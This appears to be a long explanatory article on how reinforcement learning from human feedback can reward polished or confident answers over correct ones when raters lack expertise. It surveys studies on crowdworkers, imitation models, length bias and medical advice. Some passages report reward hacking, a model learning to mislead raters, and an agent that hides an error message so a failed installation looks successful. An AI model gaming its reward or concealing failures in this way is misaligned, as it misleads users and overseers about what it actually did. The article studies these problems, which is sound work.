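# Training AI systems on feedback from people who lack expertise in the subject

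## How human ratings train a model, and what happens when the rater cannot judge the answer

A large language model is first trained to continue text, and companies then train it further to make it an assistant. In part of this further training, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a large collection of such choices trains the model to give the kind of answer that people pick. The person choosing is often a lay rater, someone who judges an answer about a drug, a contract or a piece of code without the knowledge needed to check it. Evidence on whether lay raters misjudge answers does not settle whether training on their judgements makes a model more appealing without making it more correct, because raters can err often and still train a good model if their errors do not consistently favour one kind of answer.

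### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a model on sample questions and answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. Then they collect preference pairs: the model writes two answers to one prompt, and a rater records which is better. Some interfaces also let the rater say how much better. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie, and the developers reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that an unsure rater who has to choose may record something that is not a preference at all. Lambert also stresses that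 the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong.

Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so developers build a stand-in. This is the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, for any answer. Developers fit it to the preference pairs with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

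P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two rewards. If A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would change nothing, because the differences would stay the same. Fitting adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs. The formula has no term for correctness, so whether an answer is correct can affect the fit only through the raters' choices.

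In the last step the language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a gauge of how much two probability distributions differ. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off. The ideal trained model produces an answer y with probability proportional to

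(probability of y under the starting model) × e^(r(y)/τ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large τ the model hardly moves. With a small one, slight differences in reward turn into large differences in behaviour.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly reward answers that pass an automatic check. Other models also supply many of the ratings that people once gave. But leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive asset, according to Lambert, and some newer methods that skip the reward model train on the same preference pairs.

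### Correct, approved, and predicted to be approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in this process that are easy to confuse. The oracle reward measures what developers want, such as a correct answer, and establishing it typically takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the approval that ordinary evaluation collects, typically from people in a hurry. The proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of that approval. Reinforcement learning raises the proxy reward whether or not the oracle reward rises with it.

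The approval a reward model predicts can differ from the approval people would give, because the model imitates raters imperfectly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models often learn features that correlate with human approval rather than cause it. Lambert mentions language models that repeated rare tokens (fragments of words) because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores. Anthropic's researchers measured this kind of gap by splitting a set of preference data in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with the other. At around 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

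Better reward models can narrow that gap, but not the gap between approval and correctness, since a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would reproduce all their mistakes. The second gap is also harder to notice. Wen and colleagues observe that people can simply reject outputs they recognise as bad, such as gibberish. This safeguard fails when the output contains an error that the same people would have approved.

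Economists and AI researchers know the general problem as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Reward hacking is the version that occurs in training, when the measured reward rises but performance on the intended task does not improve. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A model that hacks its reward may score well on new examples too, because the flaw is in the score itself.

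### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a rater compares a plain, correct answer with one that contains an error but has neat formatting and a confident tone. A rater who spots the error always picks the correct answer, but to one who misses it the two seem equally good, and the polish leads that rater to pick the wrong one 80% of the time. If raters spot a share d of errors, they pick the wrong answer in 0.8 × (1 − d) of comparisons.

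We can fit a simple reward model to these choices, reward = a × correct + b × polish, where "correct" and "polish" are each 1 or 0. When two answers are equally correct, raters choose the polished one over the plain one 80% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives b = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The value of a then follows from how often raters choose the plain correct answer over the polished wrong one.

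| Rater | Errors spotted | Wrong answer preferred | a (reward for being correct) | b (reward for polish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 8% | 3.83 | 1.39 |
| Lay rater | 40% | 48% | 1.47 | 1.39 |
| Weaker lay rater | 30% | 56% | 1.15 | 1.39 |

Once detection falls below 37.5%, the wrong answer wins most comparisons and b overtakes a. The effect on the model then depends on how strongly the developers optimise. If the starting model produces these two answers equally often and no others, training on the weaker lay rater's choices yields the wrong answer 56% of the time with τ at 1, which is the rater's own rate, and 92% of the time with τ at 0.1. The rater who spots 40% of errors is only slightly better, yet training on that rater's choices with τ at 0.1 cuts the wrong answer to 31%. A small difference between raters therefore determines whether training makes the wrong answer more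 or less common, and stronger optimisation enlarges the effect.

The value of a is above zero in every row, so an answer that is both correct and polished would score highest, and a model that could easily write such answers would learn to do so. Problems arise when correctness is hard to achieve and polish is easy. In the expert's reward model, full polish makes up for a 36-percentage-point drop in the chance of being correct. In the reward model of the lay rater at 40%, it makes up for a 95-point drop. In the weakest rater's reward model, no gain in accuracy can make up for a lack of polish.

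*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed evaluators through three rounds of scoring answers. They tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, regardless of whether the references were credible. They also sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which let errors go unnoticed. This supports including a polish term with a positive b, but it does not establish whether 80% is the right figure.

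Asking more people and taking the majority answer improves accuracy only if each person is right more often than not, according to Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that they judge independently. If experts each err 8% of the time, a majority of three errs less than 2% of the time. But for raters who each err 56% of the time, a majority of three errs 59% of the time (0.56³ + 3 × 0.56² × 0.44), and a majority of 101 errs about 89% of the time.

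It is generous to assume that raters err independently. Suppose the lay raters who spot 40% of errors all spot the same 40%. On the remaining errors, each rater picks the polished answer 80% of the time and a majority of three picks it 90% of the time, so the panel errs 54% of the time overall, compared with 48% for a single rater. Adding raters averages out individual mistakes but doesn't help with errors they all miss. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that annotators' mistakes can be correlated. For instance, asking annotators to pick text that meets certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions may also affect raters' state in ways that systematically distort their labels and, in turn, the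 reward model.

Real groups of raters differ less starkly than the invented ones. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each of 10,461 comparisons. On the 2,885 comparisons where each group agreed internally, crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The rate across all comparisons is probably higher, since unanimous cases tend to be easy ones. The ratings record preferences, not whether an answer was correct, so a different choice isn't necessarily an error. The two experts on an item also disagreed with each other half the time. Replacing one group with the other left the ranking of six AI models unchanged, because opposite choices largely cancelled out in the averages. But reward models learn from individual comparisons, where opposite choices may not cancel out. Jha suspects that reward models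 inherit the disagreement but did not train one to test this.

### Three reasons why a rater misses an error

The share d in the example combines limitations that need different solutions. A rater may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, the time to look for it, or access to the material that would reveal it. Casper and colleagues treat each as a separate problem.

Lack of time is the most ordinary reason raters misjudge answers. Companies often pay annotators by the example, which rewards haste, and their attention fades over a long shift. A rushed expert can miss errors that a careful amateur would find. Longer deadlines and better pay help, as far as the budget allows.

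Even an expert can misjudge an AI's behaviour without seeing everything relevant. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people were training to grasp an object. The raters saw flat pictures of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand ended up moving between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, isolate this problem by assuming a rater whose only limitation is not seeing everything. The rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to what the rater believes happened. In their example, an AI agent tries to install software, the installation fails, and the agent suppresses the error message. A user who takes a clean log as a sign of success prefers that run to one with a visible error. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF then favours whatever looks best to the rater.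 If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any resulting behaviour that falls short of the true optimum must make its performance look better than it is, sacrifice real performance to make a good impression, or do both.

The same problem occurs in everyday products. Lang and colleagues note that when ChatGPT searched the web, users did not see the pages it had read but could still give its answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Showing raters the sources or the full log would solve much of this problem, if they had time to read them.

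More time and better access do not make up for a rater's lack of knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators of machine-written summaries had unlimited time and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They class limited time and limited access as problems that better practice can address within RLHF, and the inability to judge hard tasks as a fundamental limit, though they call the distinction soft. Hiring experts is the natural remedy, but *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that people qualified to judge long answers are notoriously hard to recruit. It also reports that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best annotations can improve them further.

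Experiments often combine a lack of expertise with other handicaps. When a study gives lay people only a few minutes and no source material, they will make many mistakes, but researchers cannot attribute those mistakes to a lack of expertise. Even the definitions used by Wen and colleagues vary both expertise and time, comparing experts who have no time limit with individuals who have one.

### Paid annotators and users

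Some ratings come from annotators, who are paid to give them. AI companies typically buy annotators' work from specialist vendors, agree on long written instructions that cover awkward cases, and receive the results in weekly batches. They can test annotators before hiring them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and drop those whose work is poor. But annotators may have no interest in the questions whose answers they judge, and Casper and colleagues report that knowledge workers increasingly pass such tasks to a chatbot, which defeats the purpose of asking a human.

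Users rate answers without pay or instructions, and only when they feel like it. They usually give a thumbs up or down to one answer, with nothing to compare it to. Some training methods can use these single ratings directly. Companies can also infer what users think of an answer from their behaviour, such as asking for a new one or closing the tab. Such data are cheap and plentiful, but they can be biased or even deliberately poisoned, so Casper and colleagues see them as a temptation to cut corners.

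Users have an advantage over annotators because they know why they asked. But people usually ask a factual question because they don't know the answer, so the typical user is a lay rater when judging whether the answer is correct. Some may discover a mistake later, when the code crashes or the form is rejected, but they may already have given the answer a thumbs-up. Lambert mentions a related open question about paid work, which is whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of rewarding a model for agreeing with that person.

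### When the rater has the last word

Many of the things people ask an assistant have no correct answer, so we cannot always judge a rating by whether the rater picked the correct one, as we have so far. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rating can play, only one of which depends on the rater's knowledge of the facts.

In what Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide, and the developers can overrule an annotator they disagree with. When ratings serve as evidence, each one is a reason to believe something, and its weight depends on how well placed the rater is to know. When ratings have authority, they count because of who gave them, as votes do. A randomly chosen or representative group could have this authority if the developers have agreed to accept its decisions, but Coyne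 does not grant it to a lone annotator.

Expertise has no bearing on matters of taste, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. A user who dislikes the excited tone cannot be mistaken about disliking it, or about whether an explanation was too long for their purpose. Lay people therefore have the last word on their own tastes and needs, though whether a company must then change its product is a separate question. Coyne would mostly leave style to the developers, who own the product, with annotators supplying evidence of what customers like. For some political questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne favours giving authority to a representative group of lay people, whose decision could properly bind the developers.

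By contrast, the right medication dose does not depend on what anyone prefers, so a rating is only evidence of what it is. Under Coyne's framework, annotators for such questions should have expertise in the field. Coyne also accepts a simple majority label for factual questions, based on Condorcet's reasoning, but as the arithmetic above shows, this is safe only when raters are right more often than not.

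A single click combines a rater's judgements of every quality in an answer. A lay rater's preference for one answer about a dose may combine a sound judgement that it was easier to read with a worthless one that the dose was correct, and the reward model receives both as a single win. Vague instructions make this worse. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne argues that this left them unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne proposes splitting the task, with separate raters, instructions and rules for combining votes on each quality. In the worked example, lay people would set b and experts would set a. This costs more, and Coyne concedes that somebody still has to decide how much readability should count against a correct dose.

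## Crowdworkers and the models that imitated ChatGPT

In early 2023 several research groups thought they had found a cheap way to match ChatGPT. They fine-tuned small open models on its answers and reported results close to the original. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, put it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built their own imitations for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and evaluated them using both standard tests of knowledge and skill and crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces. The crowdworkers thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but on the tests the imitations did almost no better than the models they were built from.

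### The imitation experiment

Gudibande and colleagues collected public ChatGPT conversations as training data. About 50,000 came from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their chats, and the rest came from a research dataset and from chatbots on the Discord messaging service. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This training used no human ratings, so the experiment is evidence about whether lay raters misjudge answers, not about what happens when a model learns from their ratings.

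Seventy-one workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared answers to 255 prompts. Each worker saw a prompt and two unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a model trained to imitate it, and chose the better one or called them equal, based on overall subjective quality. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers left out prompts about code because they did not think crowdworkers could review it reliably. The workers judged the imitation model's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on about 70% of prompts.

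That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who pressed the three buttons at random would call the imitation equal or better two times in three. But the raters gave higher marks to imitations built on larger models, so they were not simply guessing.

The knowledge test was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions such as who sang a particular song. ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation training and 15 afterwards, and the smaller LLaMA fell from 17 to 10. Some of that fall may come from the format, because the test requires an exact match and the imitation models had learned to answer conversationally. The safer conclusion is that imitation added no knowledge. More imitation data did not help on exam questions or programming problems either. Narrow imitation worked much better. When the researchers trained the larger model on 6,000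 examples that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, it scored 27.

The imitations learned ChatGPT's style from the broad data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's outputs and in at least 98% of the imitations'. Raters could see these similarities, and they could see that the imitations stuck to the task, which the original models often failed to do. But nobody could tell a false statement from a true one without knowing the subject or looking it up. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitation gave an overview, four bullet points and a closing summary, much as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong throughout.

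Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers "without domain expertise or significant time investments" may miss such errors. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it directly. The raters judged answers to different prompts from those in the knowledge tests, and many chatbot requests are for writing or brainstorming, where a small model may really do as well as ChatGPT. No experts rated the same 255 pairs, so the study also can't separate the effect of lacking expertise from that of lacking time.

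### Confident wording and the errors people report

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the three researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

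| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages are rough because the 300 answers were spread over five tones (two more varied the complexity of the language), which leaves about 60 for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two answers. The gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is much larger.

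If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, over half in cautious ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones. The worked example in the previous section assumed that polish mattered only once a rater had missed the error. These results suggest that a confident tone also makes a rater more likely to miss an error.

Lack of time probably explains much of the result. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and their median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the worker had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers. Lack of access to information does not explain the result, because the instructions told workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers were not specialists in the topics either, so their main advantage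 was presumably that they checked more carefully.

Inattention is a weaker explanation. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored it below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. Raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their low opinion of an answer overall had apparently affected their judgment of its facts.

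Other crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). In a related set of answers, refusals lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it far less. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, and it can't be stronger than that because the models differed in too many other ways.

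### What experts look for in a long answer

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired 13 specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history. The specialists chose between two paragraph-length answers to each question and explained their choice, which took them 15 to 30 minutes per question. The researchers then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 by crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web sources.

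The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Experts also based their decision on completeness twice as often (12 times against 6), while crowdworkers more often decided on conciseness or specific detail. WebGPT's raters generally judged accuracy by checking whether the source documents supported a statement, which covers only part of an answer. One expert rejected an answer because it wrongly credited blood thinners with breaking down clots, a claim that someone without medical knowledge would have had little reason to question.

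The two groups judged different questions, and people who mention accuracy may still misjudge it. Both groups named ease of understanding as the deciding factor more often than anything else. Two experts picked the same answer about 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts weighing each quality differently, and advise against asking anyone, expert or not, for a single overall score.

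### Where pooled amateurs matched experts

Fifteen years before the imitation models, crowdworkers had done very well in a similar comparison. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) bought 21,690 labels on Mechanical Turk for $25.82 and compared them with expert labels on five language tasks. In one task, workers rated how strongly a headline conveyed each of six emotions, including anger and fear. Averaged over the six emotions, a single worker's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for another expert's ratings. The average of four workers' ratings did as well as one expert's, although for fear even ten workers fell slightly short.

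Other tasks had a definite answer. In one, workers read passages containing the word "president" and chose which of three senses it had. The majority of ten workers disagreed with the expert label in one of 177 cases, and in that case the expert was wrong. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another was harder, and ten workers reached 89.7% accuracy, just below the 91% to 96% at which experts agree with one another.

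Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotion in headlines. It did better on five of seven measures when trained on one crowdworker label per headline than when trained on a single expert's labels. This may be because one expert's labels all carry the same personal bias, while labels from several workers mix different biases. The result is direct evidence that lay labels can train a system as well as expert labels, at least for this kind of task.

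The researchers improved the pooled labels further by testing workers on items that experts had already labelled and weighting their votes by their accuracy. In the simplest version, a worker with accuracy p gets a vote with weight ln(p/(1 − p)). The weight is 2.2 for a worker who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 at 60% and zero at 50%. Below 50% it is negative, so the vote counts against the label the worker chose. A fuller version raised accuracy on the sentence task by about 4 percentage points.

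Snow and colleagues chose tasks they considered "natural and learnable" for non-experts. Workers needed only the headline or sentence in front of them and fluency in the language. This choice of tasks matters because mistakes under those conditions come mostly from carelessness or personal quirks, which differ between workers and largely cancel out. For emotions, the expert standard was itself an average of several people's impressions.

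A rater comparing two explanations of a machine-learning method needs to know something about the subject already. Raters who don't are likely to choose the same confident but wrong answer, and a majority vote cannot remove an error they share. Gudibande and colleagues used the majority vote of three raters, and their raters still rated the imitation models close to ChatGPT.

Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) write in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* that most research on label quality since then has also dealt with quick, simple tasks. They studied two groups of annotators, one inside IBM, where the researchers worked, and one from an outside annotation service. Both groups had to build whole conversations with a chatbot and correct its answers against source documents, a task that can't be split into small independent pieces. The IBM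 group dealt directly with the researchers, while the outside group received all its instructions through an intermediary. The IBM group produced fewer conversations, but they were better. The study did not compare levels of expertise, but it suggests that some poor work on complex tasks results from how companies organise the work.

### How a slight preference for length becomes a strong one

Raters with only a mild preference for longer answers can produce a reward model that strongly prefers them. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that WebGPT's raters had picked the longer answer 55.7% of the time, not far above chance. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, and its scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased the average answer length from 100 to 230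 tokens. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues measured how confidently the reward model ranked each pair in its training data. Its confidence was near zero on most pairs, which means it had learned little about why raters chose as they did. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently, raters had preferred the longer answer, and its confident errors usually ranked the longer answer higher. Length was an easy pattern to learn in data that were otherwise hard to predict.

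The WebGPT reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than chance, after pairs were removed until longer answers no longer had an advantage. The same method worked better on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the preferences came from upvotes. A model trained on the balanced data wrote much shorter answers and beat the standard version in 57% of comparisons.

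Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT's questions, the resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. AI models simulating human raters made these comparisons, and they may favour length themselves. But length alone does not explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-trained model's average of 118 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model pushed training towards more descriptive answers.

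A preference for length can be reasonable. In the data that Xu and colleagues assembled, the experts chose the longer answer 68% of the time, compared with 52% to 57% for WebGPT's raters, depending on which answers they were comparing. The experts cared about completeness, and a longer answer can be more complete. The preference becomes a problem when a reward model scores answers higher for length alone.

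### Reward models since 2023

The language models in these studies are long outdated, and developers have since tried to train such biases out of reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked how well this had worked by testing five reward models, four at or near the top of a public ranking and an older one for comparison.

The researchers paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with either a concise or a wordy correct answer. The older reward model gave the wordy answers higher scores. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length and appear to have overcorrected, so lay raters did not cause the bias against length.

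Reward models still preferred confident answers. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers, all five reward models preferred an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. On questions that the models got right without a user's suggestion, they preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when a user suggested it.

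Some of these biases were fairly easy to reduce. A reward model represents each answer as a vector h, a long list of numbers, before scoring it. Fein and colleagues averaged this vector over hedged answers and over direct ones, then scaled the difference between the averages to length one to get a direction p that represents hedging. They subtracted the part of each new answer's vector that lies along p, so the reward model scored h − (p·h)p instead. This reduced the penalty for hedging in every model without lowering average accuracy on a general test. The same method nearly eliminated the older model's preference for longer answers. It failed for agreement with the user, because it also removed agreement with users who were right.

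The five reward models also favoured or penalised text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The effect was weak on average, with correlations around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. An imitation model could therefore still score higher by copying the right style. *One Bias After Another* does not trace any of these biases to the people who supplied the ratings, or test how far language models pick them up in training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers smaller features of style, including paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks.

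Style also sways public votes between chatbots, and it still influences the result when an AI model is the judge. In the 2023 imitation study, GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers'. More recent AI judges have preferences that differ from people's. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's choices with those of Reddit users on replies to questions about academic life. The Reddit users tended to prefer short, informal replies, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer and more formal ones.

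## Medical and legal answers judged by the public and by professionals

People ask chatbots about symptoms, medicines, evictions and fines. In medicine and law, researchers can show the same answers to lay people and professionals, a comparison that most of the crowdworker experiments did not make. None of the researchers in this section trained a model on the ratings they collected, so their results are evidence only about whether lay people misjudge answers.

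### Medical answers of high and low accuracy

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where physicians answer patients' questions. They then had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer the same questions.

Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers classed an answer as highly accurate if no physician chose "no" and at most two chose "maybe". By this standard, 56% of the answers were highly accurate and 44% were of low accuracy. About 300 people recruited online then took part in three experiments, roughly 100 in each. Each participant saw ten questions, each with one answer drawn from a pool of 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

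In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. Except in the first row, the scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
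| Found it trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Found it complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness. Their ratings of the low-accuracy and high-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly on any measure. They were also about as willing to follow low-accuracy advice as a doctor's. But the high-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on every measure, and a study of this size could easily miss a real difference that small. Shekar and colleagues warn that people would follow potentially harmful advice, although the physicians had not rated the answers for harm and the participants only imagined being the patient.

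All three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length does not explain why people liked the AI answers. Clarity may be part of the reason. For example, one person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The AI answer is easier to read, and someone who has never heard of the condition cannot tell which answer is right.

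The doctors' answers were also not their best work. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors tend to answer questions on such forums voluntarily and probably aim to be useful rather than thorough. Some replies contained typos and broken sentences. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people would prefer GPT-3 to a doctor who was treating them.

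### How the physicians decided what was accurate

The physicians were instructed to mark an answer "no" only if it contained inaccurate information, and "maybe" if the information was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation. So an answer that three physicians marked "maybe" counted as low-accuracy even if none of them had found an error in it, and a participant who trusted it was not necessarily mistaken.

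The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of them then rated the doctors' replies, again knowing the source, and scored the AI answers significantly lower than the doctors' for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same material without knowing the source and found no significant difference. Shekar and colleagues conclude that knowing the source biased the physicians against AI. Different physicians did the two sets of ratings, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the raters. If knowing the source did lower the scores, some answers in the low-accuracy group may have been as good as those in the high-accuracy group, and lay people would have had less of a difference to detect.

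In the third experiment, lay participants also trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's (4.55 out of 5) than when they were labelled as an AI's (4.10). The label made no significant difference to trust in the low-accuracy answers. This kind of bias probably matters less when a rater compares two answers for training, because an AI has usually written both.

### When wrong advice did lower trust

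Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that lay people could often tell good medical advice from bad. They showed 115 people 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. They had an AI tool write ten exchanges with accurate advice and five with inaccurate advice. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. On average, 23% of participants thought a piece of inaccurate advice was accurate, with a range of 11% to 36% across exchanges. Between 62% and 87% recognized accurate advice as accurate, depending on the exchange. Trust did not differ significantly between people who felt confident about understanding health information and those who did not.

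The chatbot's tone made little difference. The table averages the scores that Denecke and Gabarron report for each exchange, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Advice | Intended tone | Exchanges | Sounds confident | Would follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Confident | 5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate | Tentative | 5 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate | Confident | 3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate | Tentative | 2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

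Participants thought the tentative answers sounded as confident as the confident ones. They thought inaccurate answers sounded less confident than accurate ones, whatever the intended tone, so their opinion of the advice apparently affected how confident it sounded to them. They were more willing to follow wrong advice when its tone was tentative, but only five exchanges contained wrong advice, and some of the errors were much more obvious than others. One confident answer said that heartburn is never dangerous and can be ignored, and 11% of participants thought this accurate. A tentative answer said that a headache with disturbed vision was probably due to eye strain, and 36% accepted it.

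Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers miss more errors in assertive answers is better supported, because Denecke and Gabarron did not vary tone and accuracy independently or check that readers could tell the tones apart. Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% without one. Both the wording of the disclaimers and the seriousness of the symptoms varied.

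Both medical studies asked people whether they would follow the advice, so we can compare them on a common scale. Suppose we draw one rating of a more accurate answer and one of a less accurate answer at random, and assume that the ratings follow a bell curve. The more accurate answer gets the higher rating about 54% of the time with the averages and spreads that Shekar and colleagues report, and about 83% of the time with those that Denecke and Gabarron report. Raters at 83% would be very useful to a developer, much more so than raters at 54%.

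Several differences in design could account for this gap. Denecke and Gabarron used deliberately wrong advice about familiar complaints. The low-accuracy answers from GPT-3 were not deliberately wrong, some were only debatable, and the questions included drug interactions and nerve pain after a brain injury. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which advice was accurate without a clinician, so the errors in the wrong advice were ones that people outside medicine could recognise.

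The two studies also asked different questions. Shekar and colleagues asked for a yes or no on whether an answer was a "valid response", and someone might say yes to any reply that addressed the question. Denecke and Gabarron asked whether the advice was accurate and included a neutral option, which about a fifth of participants chose for the wrong advice. Their participants also saw three answers about each complaint in a fixed order, so many of them could compare a wrong answer with a right one. Shekar's participants saw ten randomly chosen answers, mostly to different questions.

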